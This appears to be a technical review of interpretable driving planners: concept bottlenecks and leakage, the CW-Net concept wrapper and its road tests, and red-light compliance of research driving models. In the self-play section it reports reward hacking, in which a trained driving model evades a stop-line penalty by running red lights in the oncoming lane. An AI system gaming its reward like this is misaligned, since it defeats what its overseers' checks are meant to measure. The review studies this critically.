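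Later designs replaced the hand-written controller with a learned one. *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021) trains a controller by trial and error on a similar list of inputs, including the state of the nearest traffic light. The inputs remain readable, but no line of code specifies how "red" affects the speed, so a tester has to change the light's state in the input and observe how the speed responds.

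### The concept bottleneck

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, put this type of design into a general form. A network g turns the input x into predicted concepts, and a function f turns those into the output:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ).

Training requires examples labelled with both the correct concepts c and the correct output y. Koh and colleagues compare three methods:

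- **Independent.** g learns to predict the concepts from the input, while f learns to predict the output from the true concepts.
- **Sequential.** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including their errors.
- **Joint.** Both learn together, by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ).

In the joint loss, L_Y measures the error in the output, L_C measures the error in each concept, and λ sets the weight of the concept error. When λ is zero, nothing trains the concept values to match their names, and the model is an ordinary network with one narrow layer.

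The main advantage is that a person can correct a concept by hand and rerun f. Suppose the car is travelling at 12 m/s and g outputs "red: no" and "stop line: 25 m". From these values and the measured speed, f plans to hold 12 m/s. An engineer sees in the image that the light is red and corrects the first value. Now f plans to brake at 2.88 m/s², which would slow the car to 0.5 m/s after four seconds. If g had also wrongly placed the stop line 40 m away, correcting only the colour would give braking of 1.8 m/s² and a planned speed of 4.8 m/s after four seconds, so the engineer would need to correct the distance too.

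This is a cleaner test than overwriting a value in a planner that also receives camera features, because f receives no image that could conflict with the new value. It still tests only f, not whether g's output is correct for real lights.

Koh and colleagues tried such corrections on medical images and bird photographs. One model graded knee arthritis from X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. Correcting just two of them cut its typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. In a joint model with λ at only 0.01, however, substituting the true concept values slightly increased the error, because the model's own values no longer matched the concepts they were named after. The independent model improved the most when all ten concepts were corrected, since its f had learned from true values, but it did slightly worse than the others without corrections.

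The bottleneck did not always reduce accuracy. On the X-rays, all three versions were at least as accurate as a standard network. On a test with 200 bird species, the standard network misidentified 17.5% of the birds, the joint model 19.9% and the independent model 24%. A network that reported concepts as a separate output had the lowest error rate, 16.2%, but editing its concepts would not change its answer.

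### Phrases as concepts

Koh and colleagues needed a label for every concept. Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* by using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They collected 643 short descriptions of driving scenes, some written by the language model GPT-3.5 and some adapted from the human descriptions in nuScenes. CLIP turns each video frame and each description into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity between the two lists is the description's score for that frame. A sequence model called Longformer then takes the scores over time as input and predicts either the steering angle or the distance to the car ahead.

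The researchers used 250 nuScenes scenes and part of Comma2k19, a collection of mostly highway commutes around San Francisco. They compared the phrases with an earlier gap-prediction model, GapFormer, and with unnamed features from three standard image networks (ResNet, ViT and CLIP itself), each feeding the same sequence model. The table gives the mean absolute errors when a model predicted one target at a time.

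| Input or model | Gap, Comma2k19 (m) | Steering, Comma2k19 | Gap, nuScenes (m) | Steering, nuScenes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 643 phrases | 0.97 | 0.70 | 4.21 | 1.89 |
| ResNet | 3.79 | 0.03 | 26.5 | 5.87 |
| ViT | 5.23 | 0.06 | 1.31 | 3.75 |
| CLIP | 7.95 | 0.03 | 5.46 | 0.57 |
| GapFormer | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

Echterhoff and colleagues call the phrases competitive. That is fair for predicting the gap, although GapFormer does better on both datasets. On Comma2k19, however, the steering error with phrases is more than 20 times the error with ResNet or CLIP features.

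The phrases may contribute little to this performance. The sequence model also receives the car's past speed, steering angle and gap to the car ahead, and the last gap predicts the next one very well. With 48 phrases picked at random, the gap error on nuScenes fell to 0.02 m. No description of a scene conveys a distance to within two centimetres, so the recorded gap probably accounts for most of the accuracy. A run with the history and no phrases would show how much the phrases add, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

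The full list of 643 phrases is also hardly a bottleneck. The CLIP features in the comparison have 512 numbers per frame. If the phrase scores come from the same features, each score is a weighted sum of those numbers, after scaling. One can generally recover all 512 numbers from 643 different weighted sums, so the layer may pass on nearly everything in the CLIP features, whether or not any phrase names it.

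The phrases are reasonable descriptions of the scenes. Gaps under 10 m coincided with phrases about nearby vehicles or cars in the lane ahead, and gaps over 50 m with phrases about a clear view, difficult lighting or night. Crowdworkers judged the three leading phrases for short clips, and by majority vote at least one was correct in 94% of the nuScenes clips and 90% of the Comma2k19 clips. Individual workers found all three correct only 23% and 19% of the time, respectively. These figures measure plausibility, meaning whether a phrase fits the scene. Changing the scores by hand would test faithfulness, but Echterhoff and colleagues left that to future work.

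The system also represents almost nothing about traffic lights. Only one of the phrases printed in the paper, "a pedestrian crossing traffic light", mentions one, and it doesn't specify the colour. "A photo of a red traffic light" would be easy to add, but a score for the whole image would not show which lane the light governs. The model also predicts a following distance rather than the car's speed.

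### Missing concepts and costly labels

A strict bottleneck can't respond to anything its designers left out of the list of concepts. If a police officer waves traffic through a red light and the list doesn't include police officers, f receives the same values as at any other red light and must produce the same plan. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) found in an experiment with bird photographs that accuracy falls when the list of concepts is short, especially for independently trained models.

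The loss of accuracy can be small when the output is coarse. Karuppasamy, Gangisetty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction*, built a bottleneck that predicts a human driver's next manoeuvre from video of the road and of where the driver is looking. It has seven possible outputs, such as "left turn" and "slow/stop", and 17 concepts describing the road situation. Adding a plain bottleneck lowered accuracy from 74.8% to 74.1% with one video network and from 72.5% to 67.0% with another. A planner must choose exact speeds as well as a manoeuvre, so a bottleneck may reduce its accuracy by more than this.

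Adding a direct path from the image to the output could make up for missing concepts, but Koh and colleagues point out that this undermines manual corrections, because the direct path may contain its own version of the corrected concept. CW-Net, the system in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024), instead adds concepts to a planner that already works.

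A longer list of concepts requires more labels, and useful concepts may be rare in the data. Karuppasamy and colleagues annotated 1,568 clips, but "nearing an intersection and traffic light is green" applied only 15 times. BDD-OIA, a dataset of complicated street scenes presented in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), has far more traffic-light labels. Its annotators gave a green light as a reason for moving forward 7,805 times and a traffic light as a reason for stopping or slowing 5,381 times. They gave a person in the way as a reason only 163 times.

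Labels like these can also mean something different from their names. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) compares two BDD-OIA images in which pedestrians are crossing in front of a stopped car. Only one is labeled "pedestrian", because in the other the car had stopped for a red light. The label therefore marks pedestrians only when they are the reason the car stopped. A network trained on it has to consider the traffic light before it reports a pedestrian, which mixes the two concepts.

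Writing f as a fixed traffic rule and letting g learn from correct actions alone reduces the need for labels, but it doesn't ensure that g learns the right concepts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) shows why, using the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian". A scene can contain neither, only a red light, only a pedestrian, or both. To get every action right, g must output "neither" for the empty scene, but for each of the other three it can output a red light, a pedestrian or both, since all of these lead to a stop. The paper's method of counting solutions therefore gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 versions of g that get every action right, only one of which names the concepts correctly.

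One of the other 26 labels every pedestrian as a red light. The car still stops whenever it should, but its explanations are wrong, and they become dangerous if the rule changes. Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing the concepts in an autonomous ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, which would then ignore pedestrians too.

On BDD-OIA, the model scored 71.4 for actions but only 39.4 for concepts when it learned without concept labels. (The scores are F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 100.) With labels, the concept score rose to 60.5 and the action score fell modestly to 68.2. A concept score of 60.5 is still poor for values that are supposed to explain an action.

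### When "red" means more than red

Even with good labels, a value can carry more information than its name describes, which researchers call leakage. Most bottlenecks pass on a score between 0 and 1 instead of a plain yes or no, and the exact score can carry the extra information.

Take an invented planner whose only concept is a "red" score s. Its planned speed four seconds ahead is 12(1 − 2s) m/s if s is below 0.5, and zero otherwise. The training scenes include stopped cars, which are not on the list. Joint training rewards g for getting the speed right, so g learns to raise the score a little when a stopped car is ahead:

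| Scene | "Red" score | Colour after rounding | Planned speed (m/s) |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Green, clear road | 0.02 | green | 11.5 |
| Green, stopped car ahead | 0.45 | green | 1.2 |
| Red, clear road | 0.98 | red | 0 |

Rounding the "red" score gives the right colour every time, so the concept is perfect by the usual measure. In the middle row, though, the score of 0.45 slows the car because another car has stopped. An engineer might read 0.45 as doubt about the light and, seeing that it is green, correct the score to 0. The new score is right about the light but makes the plan worse, because the planned speed jumps to 12 m/s, towards the stopped car.

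*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the scores give about the output beyond what the rounded values give. In the example, if the two green scenes are equally common, knowing only that the light is green leaves driving on and nearly stopping equally likely. The score shows which one applies, so it leaks one bit in green scenes. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead measures how far a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor given only the true concepts. A predictor given only "green" would have to make the same plan in both green scenes, so a model that gets both right must be using other information.

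Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to predict whether a digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using images that contained neither. Then they trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. True concept labels would have been useless because every answer was "no", and guessing would have been right half the time. The second network reached 69% because the scores recorded how much each digit resembled a 4 or a 5. The first network was trained without the odd-even task, so training the networks separately doesn't prevent leakage.

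Their next experiment is closer to the planner with the missing car, because the correct answer depended on three independent concepts and the model had only two of them. A network given the true values of those two scored 0.875, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999 because its values for those two concepts also encoded the third.

When Karuppasamy and colleagues set λ to zero in their driver-prediction model, so that the 17 values had no tie to their names, the model still predicted 72.1% of manoeuvres correctly, but its explanations were never right. With λ at 0.5, it predicted 73.2% correctly, and 28.3% of its explanations were right. These results suggest that a layer of 17 numbers can carry the information the task needs with or without meaningful names. Some current planners use unnamed values by design. *NTR* (2026) studies one modelled on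 DrivoR, in which a small set of learned "scene tokens" forms the bottleneck between the cameras and the plan. Because the tokens have no names, the bottleneck alone makes the plan no easier to explain.

The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches f. In the invented planner, this would stop the leak, but the car would drive at the stopped vehicle in the middle row. Adding "stopped car ahead" to the list would solve both problems. Rounding is less effective with long lists, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together carry a good deal of information about an image. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes training each internal value to be predictable from its own concept, which would push the two green scenes towards the same score.

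Espinosa Zarlenga objects to treating all leakage as a fault. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that leaks nothing will often be inaccurate. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage can be benign if training also minimises the error that remains after someone enters the true concepts. In the invented planner, setting "red" to 0 would then no longer send the car towards the stopped vehicle. The planner would have to store the information about that vehicle where the correction doesn't erase it, such as in extra numbers attached to the concept.

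This is a good answer to the complaint that leakage ruins corrections by hand, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants to know why the car slowed. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. That seems too strong for a planner that receives only rounded, named values, because those values and f determine the whole plan, even if it is a bad one. With benign leakage, the car may avoid the stopped vehicle while its log shows only a green light. An engineer would have to edit the vehicle out of the image and rerun the model to find out why the car slowed.

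## Can concepts be fitted to a planner that already drives?

A company whose planner already drives well can keep most of the trained network and insert a list of concepts just before the network chooses a plan, rather than rebuild the planner around them. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, at MIT and the driverless-car company Motional, built such a system, called CW-Net (concept-wrapper network). They presented it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and published the final version in *Nature* in September 2026. They tested it in simulation and in a real car, and they claim that its explanations are causally faithful, because the planner bases its final choice only on the concepts.

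### Choosing among candidate plans

The planner inside CW-Net doesn't receive camera images. A separate perception module first turns the sensor data into a symbolic scene, which describes the car, the other road users, the map and the route. The planner then works in four steps:

1. A trajectory generator G proposes a set of candidate plans, τ₁ to τₖ.
2. A scene encoder H turns the symbolic scene into a list of numbers, h.
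3. A second encoder E combines h with each candidate plan, giving zᵢ = E(h, τᵢ).
4. A reward layer R gives each candidate a score, rᵢ = R(zᵢ), and the planner outputs the candidate with the highest score.

The score estimates how closely a candidate resembles what a human driver would do. Kenny and colleagues trained the planner on 80 hours of expert driving with inverse reinforcement learning, a method that looks for a scoring rule under which the human driving scores highest. For the car approaching a red light at 12 m/s, the generator might propose holding that speed, braking at 2.88 m/s² to stop at the line, or braking harder and stopping short of it. If the reward layer has learned well, it gives the highest score to stopping at the line.

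This design is a variant of DriveIRL, a planner that had already driven in heavy traffic. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that on the Las Vegas Strip, a car using DriveIRL drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route. The operator took over in zones where the test rules required it, and twice because the car behaved badly. With an added safety filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only in the required zones.

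Newer planners have improved on DriveIRL. *TreeIRL* (2025) presents one that avoids some of DriveIRL's collisions in simulation. Motional's Momchil Tomov, a co-author of the CW-Net paper, acknowledges in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that the team used an early experimental planner with "notable gaps". The faults CW-Net exposed are therefore poor evidence about current planners, but they gave the researchers something to explain.

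### Replacing the final layer

CW-Net removes the reward layer R and puts two new parts in its place. A concept classifier C turns each zᵢ into values for a list of named situations, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". A new reward layer R′ then computes the score from those values alone:

r′ᵢ = R′(C(E(h, τᵢ))).

As before, the planner outputs the candidate with the highest score. A display in the car shows the concept values for the chosen plan as percentages.

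Kenny and colleagues froze G, H and E and trained only the two new parts, C and R′. C learned to match labels for the type of situation in each recorded scene, while R′ learned to choose the same plans as the original planner. The training set contained 130 million examples, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. Freezing the rest of the network avoids retraining it, but limits C to the information that the old encoders preserve.

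In closed-loop simulation on nuPlan, the original planner was competitive with the best entries in a public nuPlan competition, though somewhat weak when starting from a standstill. Adding CW-Net changed each driving measure by at most 1%. Since R′ had learned to copy the original planner's choices, this mainly shows that the copying worked. Peng (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability in Autonomous Driving Models*, fitted concept layers to a different pre-trained driving model and also found that accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

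The concepts were much less accurate. In the preprint, the average accuracy across concepts was 54%, with 77% recall, 23% precision and an F1 score of 0.31. On average, C therefore detected most of the situations it was meant to detect, but less than a quarter of its detections were correct. These figures are hard to reconcile with MIT News's statement that the large dataset lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. The published paper's supplementary results also contain classification errors, according to The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*.

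Good driving combined with poor concept accuracy suggests leakage. If R′ had used the concept values only as correct reports of the situations they name, so many errors should have made its driving worse. The concepts may also be hard to learn. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (2023) found that, in other kinds of network, concepts are often harder to learn than the outputs they are supposed to explain.

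### A traffic-light concept without a colour

*New MIT Study Explores Improving Autonomous Driving Tech* (Chemello, 2026) lists "traffic light" among CW-Net's concepts. In the preprint, this concept means only that the car is close to a traffic light. It doesn't include the light's colour or the lane that the light governs, so CW-Net can't use it to report a red light as its reason for stopping.

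C also classified this concept badly, with an accuracy of 0.39, precision of 0.16, recall of 0.62 and an F1 score of 0.25. If these figures all describe the same set of scenes, they imply the following numbers for every 1,000 scenes:

| | C reports a traffic light nearby | C doesn't report one |
|---|---:|---:|
| Label: close to a traffic light | 104 | 64 |
| Label: not close to a traffic light | 546 | 286 |

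C indicates a nearby light in 62% of the scenes that have one and in about 66% of the scenes that don't, so flagging scenes at random would work about as well. A high reading for this concept in the preprint's version therefore gave a safety driver no useful evidence that a traffic light was nearby.

Even a perfect version of the concept couldn't explain why the car in the running example slowed down, because the car is close to a traffic light whether the light is red or green. The concept would have the same value whether the car planned to stop or to continue at 12 m/s. The red-light flag that Sauer and colleagues used had an awkward definition, but it did change with the colour.

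CW-Net would need a concept such as "red light for my lane", and recorded scenes labelled with it, to report the colour. Peng's method might reduce the labelling work, because it uses existing vision models to find objects in each frame and builds concept labels from the results. The designer can then change the list of concepts without relabelling the data by hand. The method can probably find red lamps, but deciding which lane each one governs is harder.

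The planner would also need to receive the light's colour. The preprint's diagram of the symbolic scene has no separate entry for traffic signals, though the map data could include them. If the colour is missing from the scene, or the frozen encoders discard it, training C on better labels won't supply it.

### Three unexpected stops

Kenny and colleagues tested CW-Net on a closed course and a private lot, with an experienced safety driver behind the wheel. They describe three situations in which the driver misunderstood why the car had stopped.

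In the first, the car kept stopping shortly before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the display showed a high value for the concept "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. The driver moved the car away from them by hand and switched self-driving back on. The concept's value fell and the car drove off.

This result supports the view that the parked cars caused the stop, although moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else. It isn't evidence that the concept controlled the stop, because this test used a different version of CW-Net, in which the concept classifier runs in parallel with the original reward layer and doesn't affect the choice of plan. The display can still be useful, but the argument for causal faithfulness doesn't apply to it. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations*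 (2026) finds a related problem with methods that discover concepts without labels. The usual tests of these methods can give high faithfulness scores even when the explanations don't clearly lead to the model's output.

In the second situation, the car reliably stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped at the same place. The speed and the concept value followed almost the same course as before, with differences of 1.6 and 1.12 on a measure that averaged over 200 for unrelated events.

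Removing the cone showed that it was not needed for the stop. It didn't show that the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" caused the stop, because the researchers changed the street and not the concept's value. A direct test would lower that value for every candidate plan and rerun R′ to see whether it still selects a plan that stops. An engineer could run this test on recorded data.

The third situation involved a cyclist. The car stopped safely every time, but the reading for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The researchers had told the driver to switch on self-driving at whatever speed felt safe. The driver at first approached from far back at a fairly high speed, but became more cautious after noticing the low reading and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds.

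A later analysis showed that this caution was justified. Perception had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists and was choosing plans that would have hit the person. The car's rule-based backup system had overruled the planner and braked. The display showed only a low percentage, and the later analysis found the reason, although MIT News credits the explanations with revealing that the planner wasn't properly configured to detect cyclists.

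The preprint is not entirely consistent about that reason either. Its conclusion suggests that the training data may have contained too few cyclists, or that the training method handled rare concepts poorly. But if the planner receives no useful information about cyclists, more examples won't help until it gets the missing inputs.

### An explanation of one module

In the cyclist test, the backup system braked the car while the concepts were supporting a plan to keep going. This contradicts the strongest version of the claim about CW-Net, Tomov's statement that if the car brakes, "it's because a given concept triggered it". CW-Net explains how the planner chose its plan, but the car doesn't always follow that plan.

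The same limit applies to the modules before the choice. If the perception module misclassified a green light as red, a future version of CW-Net with a red-light concept could faithfully display "red light" but wouldn't explain the mistake.

The trajectory generator can also cause failures. If it proposes no plan that stops within 25 m, R′ can only choose the least bad candidate, even if every concept value is right. Kenny and colleagues left out a fourth road-test case because the trajectory generator had failed, so the concepts couldn't have explained the car's behaviour.

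In the cyclist's case, the low reading showed the driver that the planner was not responding to the cyclist, which was not apparent from the car's behaviour. But it didn't explain why the car stopped. For that, an engineer would also need a record of which module triggered the braking.

### What the concept values mean

The argument for faithfulness holds within the planner, because R′ receives only the concept values, so two candidates with identical values must get identical scores. This is an advantage over a written explanation produced after the choice, but it doesn't guarantee that each value measures what its name suggests.

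The training labels describe the scene, which is the same for every candidate plan. If "approaching stopped vehicle" and the other concepts depended only on the scene, each concept would have the same value for every candidate, and R′ would give every plan the same score. The planner can choose only if the values differ between candidates, so the values must also contain information about the plans.

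A high value for "approaching stopped vehicle" is therefore better understood as a sign that this plan, in this scene, resembles driving from recordings with that label. Kenny and colleagues give a similar account of the stop by the cone, in which the planner matched the situation to training scenes with that label and so favoured the stopping behaviour in those scenes. They argue that the explanation is faithful even though the street was empty, because it identifies the mistake that made the car stop. This is a fair defence of a false concept value, but it doesn't establish which of the displayed concepts decided the choice.

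That can be hard to tell. Suppose, for example, that R′ uses only two concepts and computes the score as 2 × "approaching stopped vehicle" − 3 × "close to another vehicle".

| Candidate plan | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hold speed | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| Brake to a stop | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.84 |

The planner chooses to brake, and the display shows 72% for "approaching stopped vehicle" and 20% for "close to another vehicle". The first concept accounts for only 0.04 of the 1.24-point difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected plans. The other 1.20 points come from "close to another vehicle", which is low for the chosen plan and high for the rejected one. A safety driver looking at the display would naturally conclude that the car is braking for a stopped vehicle. Displaying the differences between the best two candidates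 would give a more accurate reason than displaying the winner's values.

Because the concept values depend on the plan, the road-test results are also harder to interpret. In those tests, the car tended to slow when the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose above 50%, and Kenny and colleagues call the concept a powerful predictor of braking. But a plan to stop may itself raise the value, since cars recorded approaching a stopped vehicle are usually slowing down. The correlation would then appear even if another concept had caused the car to slow.

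Such leakage also makes concepts harder to correct by hand. Setting "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero for every candidate plan would remove a false report, but it would also erase any information the value held about how the plans differ.

CW-Net also doesn't show why a concept has a high value, a limit that Kenny and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest combining it with their earlier system, PW-Net, which compared the current situation with specific recorded examples. An engineer could then look at the recordings that most resembled the stop by the cone and try to find what they had in common with the empty lot.

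Finally, a concept that affects the planner's choice can still be a shortcut. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that ordinary concept bottlenecks learn correlations without distinguishing causal from spurious ones. R′ could therefore learn to prefer slow plans whenever "close to a traffic light" is high, and the car would slow even at a green light on an empty road.

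### Whether people understood the car better

Kenny and colleagues also tested whether the explanations would change the minds of people other than the safety driver. In an online study with 120 participants, they recreated the main events of the three road situations. One group saw CW-Net's explanations, and a control group saw generic explanations meant to require similar mental effort. Everyone then rated how strongly they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken idea of why the car behaved as it did.

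Average agreement was 3.37 in the group that saw the concepts and 5.46 in the control group. The difference was about 1.6 standard deviations (Cohen's d = 1.58), which is very large for a study of this kind. But the researchers chose three situations in which the driver was wrong and the display suggested a better action. A convincing false explanation might have lowered agreement just as much. Because the concepts were often wrong in the preprint, it would be useful to know what people believe when the driver is right and the display is misleading.

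The published paper includes further studies that come closer to testing prediction. The Rundown describes one with nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another with 99 participants in the analysis. The second compared the concept display with information about speed and steering, a more demanding test than comparing it with a generic explanation. The researchers reported that the concepts helped people predict the car's behaviour, including during surprising events.

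The public-road recordings in the 99-person study came from a human-driven car, so the concepts weren't controlling its movements. The study's better predictions are evidence that the display is informative, but they can't confirm that it is causally faithful. No study has yet established that CW-Net reduces crashes.

A safety driver must also have time to use the information. The Rundown reports that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages, and that the researchers warn against distracting displays in production cars. At 12 m/s, a driver who spends one second reading the display covers nearly half of the 25 m to the stop line in that time.

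## Do driving models obey red lights, and does supplying the colour help?

A red light can explain a car's speed only if the car slows for red lights. Many research models often fail to slow for them when driving on their own in a simulator, and at least one runs more red lights than it stops at.

### Research models at red lights

The highest rates come from *LaWanle*, a study of why driving models fail at turns. It used Odyssey, a simulator that recreates 100 city routes from nuPlan recordings and lets a model drive each for up to 100 seconds. It counted the red lights that six models met and ran, and gives exact figures for three of the models.

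| Model | Red lights met | Red lights run | Share run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| garage, a planner with one front camera | 57 | 18 | 32% |
| The researchers' own model | 64 | 27 | 42% |
| AutoVLA, a vision-language-action model | 54 | 32 | 59% |

The other three models (UniAD, DrivoR and WA-JEPA) fall between garage and AutoVLA. The researchers did not take this measurement for NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5.

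Each model drove the routes only once. Treating every light as an independent trial gives 95% intervals of roughly 20–44% for garage and 46–72% for AutoVLA. These two probably differ, but the order of the models between them is uncertain. A count for the recorded human drivers would show how many violations come from errors in the simulator's traffic-light data.

Garage's lower rate may not mean that it responds better to the colour. It stalled on 12% of the Odyssey turns, more than twice the share for any other model, and a car that tends to stand still will stop at some red lights by accident. The researchers made their own model by retraining part of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, but the closed-loop stage of this training corrected only the model's path. Its speed came from its own plan and a set of rules for curves and cars ahead.

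These failures are easy to miss in benchmark scores. DrivoR scored above 98 for traffic-light compliance on NAVSIM, yet ran at least 32% of the red lights it met on Odyssey. Other benchmarks don't score red-light compliance at all. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports that AlpaSim, another simulator built from real recordings, gives a drive zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 m or more from its route. Otherwise the score is min(p/0.8, 1), where p is the car's progress relative to the recorded drive. A car that runs every red light without hitting anything can therefore get full marks. The turning test in *LaWanle* also passes a car that turns through a red light.

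Violations were rarer in the CARLA simulator, though they were counted differently. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 100 routes with roadworks, jaywalking pedestrians and people hidden from view. LEAD, which uses cameras, laser scanners and radar, ran a red light on 3 routes. SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that uses only cameras, did so on 6.

All three of LEAD's violations and four of SimLingo's six happened on clear days. Sahu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models can detect the signal but fail to infer that it requires a stop. The numbers are small for such a conclusion. Only 34 of the 100 routes had clear daytime weather. If violations fell on routes at random, the chance of all three of LEAD's falling on clear-day routes would be about 4%, and the chance of at least four of SimLingo's six doing so would be about 10%. Each route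 also ran in only one kind of weather, so the clear-day routes may simply have had more red lights.

These rates describe research models in simulators, often with camera views or route instructions that differ from those in training, so they do not apply to commercial driverless cars. A car on public roads may also have a separate traffic-light detector, or a rule-based backup like the one that stopped Motional's test car for the cyclist. Similarly, the result for the retrained openpilot model does not apply to cars that run openpilot itself.

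### What counts as running a red light

The number of violations depends on where the rule requires the car to be when the light turns red. Suppose a car 4.5 m long is travelling at 12 m/s, the stop line is 6 m before the intersection, and the intersection is 20 m across. The table shows how long before red the front of the car must cross the stop line under four possible rules.

| What must happen before the light turns red | Front of car past the line (m) | Time before red (s) |
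|---|---:|---:|
| The front crosses the stop line | 0 | 0 |
| The whole car crosses the stop line | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| The whole car enters the intersection | 10.5 | 0.9 |
| The whole car leaves the intersection | 30.5 | 2.5 |

A car that reaches the line 0.6 seconds before the light turns red is 7.2 m past it when the light changes. The same drive obeys the first two rules in the table and breaks the other two.

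The models in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* learned by driving among copies of themselves. Training penalised a car for touching the stop line at a red light, whereas CARLA expects the whole car to be in the intersection before the light turns red. This difference probably accounts for about 84% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected.

The gap doesn't explain all the violations. On CARLA's standard test routes, the model had a red-light infraction rate of 2.20, compared with 0.01 for Gigaflow, an earlier model trained in a similar way. Removing 84% of the violations would still leave a rate of about 0.35. Gigaflow learned from a similar traffic-light penalty, as far as the researchers could tell, but it rarely broke CARLA's rule.

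Traffic-light timing in training may have contributed. The lights changed at random, and each colour lasted between half a second and ten seconds. A real yellow light gives a driver several seconds' notice, but a yellow in training could end after half a second, which made it a much less useful signal to start braking.

In the remaining 16% of violations, the car drove around the stop line. The line covered only the lane entering the intersection, so the model could avoid the penalty by running the red light in the oncoming lane. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. The light's colour probably affected the steering in these plans, but it didn't make the car stop. A tester who measured only whether the plan depended on the colour would have missed the problem.

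Other studies define violations differently. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) also counts a violation when a vehicle stays stopped although its direction has a green light, so a model can't get a perfect score by never moving.

The 3% and 6% from Sahu and colleagues are also shares of routes, whereas the 32–59% on Odyssey is a share of lights. If a model runs 10% of the red lights it meets and each route has five of them, it will run at least one on 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of its routes. Without knowing how many red lights the CARLA routes contained, one can't tell how far apart the two results are.

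### Two looser ways to include the colour

A designer who wants a model to respond to red lights can supply the colour without forcing the whole plan through a concept bottleneck. One way is to give the model the colour as an input. Another is to train the model to report the colour as an extra output, sometimes through a token reserved for that purpose. The paths from the images to the plan look like this:

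- **Bottleneck:** images → named concepts → plan
- **Colour as an input:** images or scene data + colour → network → plan
- **Colour as an extra output:** images → shared network → plan; shared network → colour
- **Colour in a reserved token:** images + blank token → language model → plan; token → colour

In every design except the bottleneck, the model can plan without using the light's colour. For example, a network that takes the colour as an input can give it no weight and brake for stopped cars instead.

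When a network reports the light's colour as an extra output, training typically minimises the error in the plan plus a weighted error in the reported colour. Neither term compares the two outputs, so both errors can be small even if the plan doesn't depend on the colour.

The self-play study contains a clear example of an unused input, although it concerns yielding rather than traffic lights. The study used 63 scenes in which two cars would collide if both kept their speed, and one of the cars had a stop line in front of it. The model received the line's position as an input, but hiding the lines changed the yielding behaviour in only one scene. Training did not reward yielding at these lines, so little in training would have taught the model to use them.

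### The colour as an input: DriveZero

*DriveZero* (2026), from researchers at the carmaker Xiaomi, tests the effect of giving a planner the light's colour directly. The system has a "teacher" that drives from exact data about the scene and a "student" that learns to copy it using only cameras. The traffic-light experiments use the teacher, which learns by trial and error in simulated scenes based on nuPlan recordings. It controls the car by choosing how quickly to change its acceleration and steering.

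The teacher's map consists of short segments, each of which can carry a traffic-light feature with the value unknown, red, yellow or green. This links the colour to a particular stretch of road rather than to the whole scene. The researchers trained one policy with this feature and one without it. In a second experiment, they compared a policy that had the feature with one that also received a training reward for obeying red lights.

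Each policy was tested on three sets of nuPlan scenes and scored from 0 to 100. Each set has a replay version, in which other road users follow the recording, and a reactive version, in which many of the vehicles adjust their speed to the traffic ahead.

| Test | No colour | Colour | Colour, second experiment | Colour and red-light reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Val14, replay | 93.35 | 94.76 | 94.29 | 93.08 |
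| Val14, reactive | 93.19 | 93.62 | 93.19 | 91.35 |
| Test14-hard, replay | 86.49 | 88.35 | 84.85 | 81.71 |
| Test14-hard, reactive | 85.41 | 85.70 | 85.65 | 82.96 |
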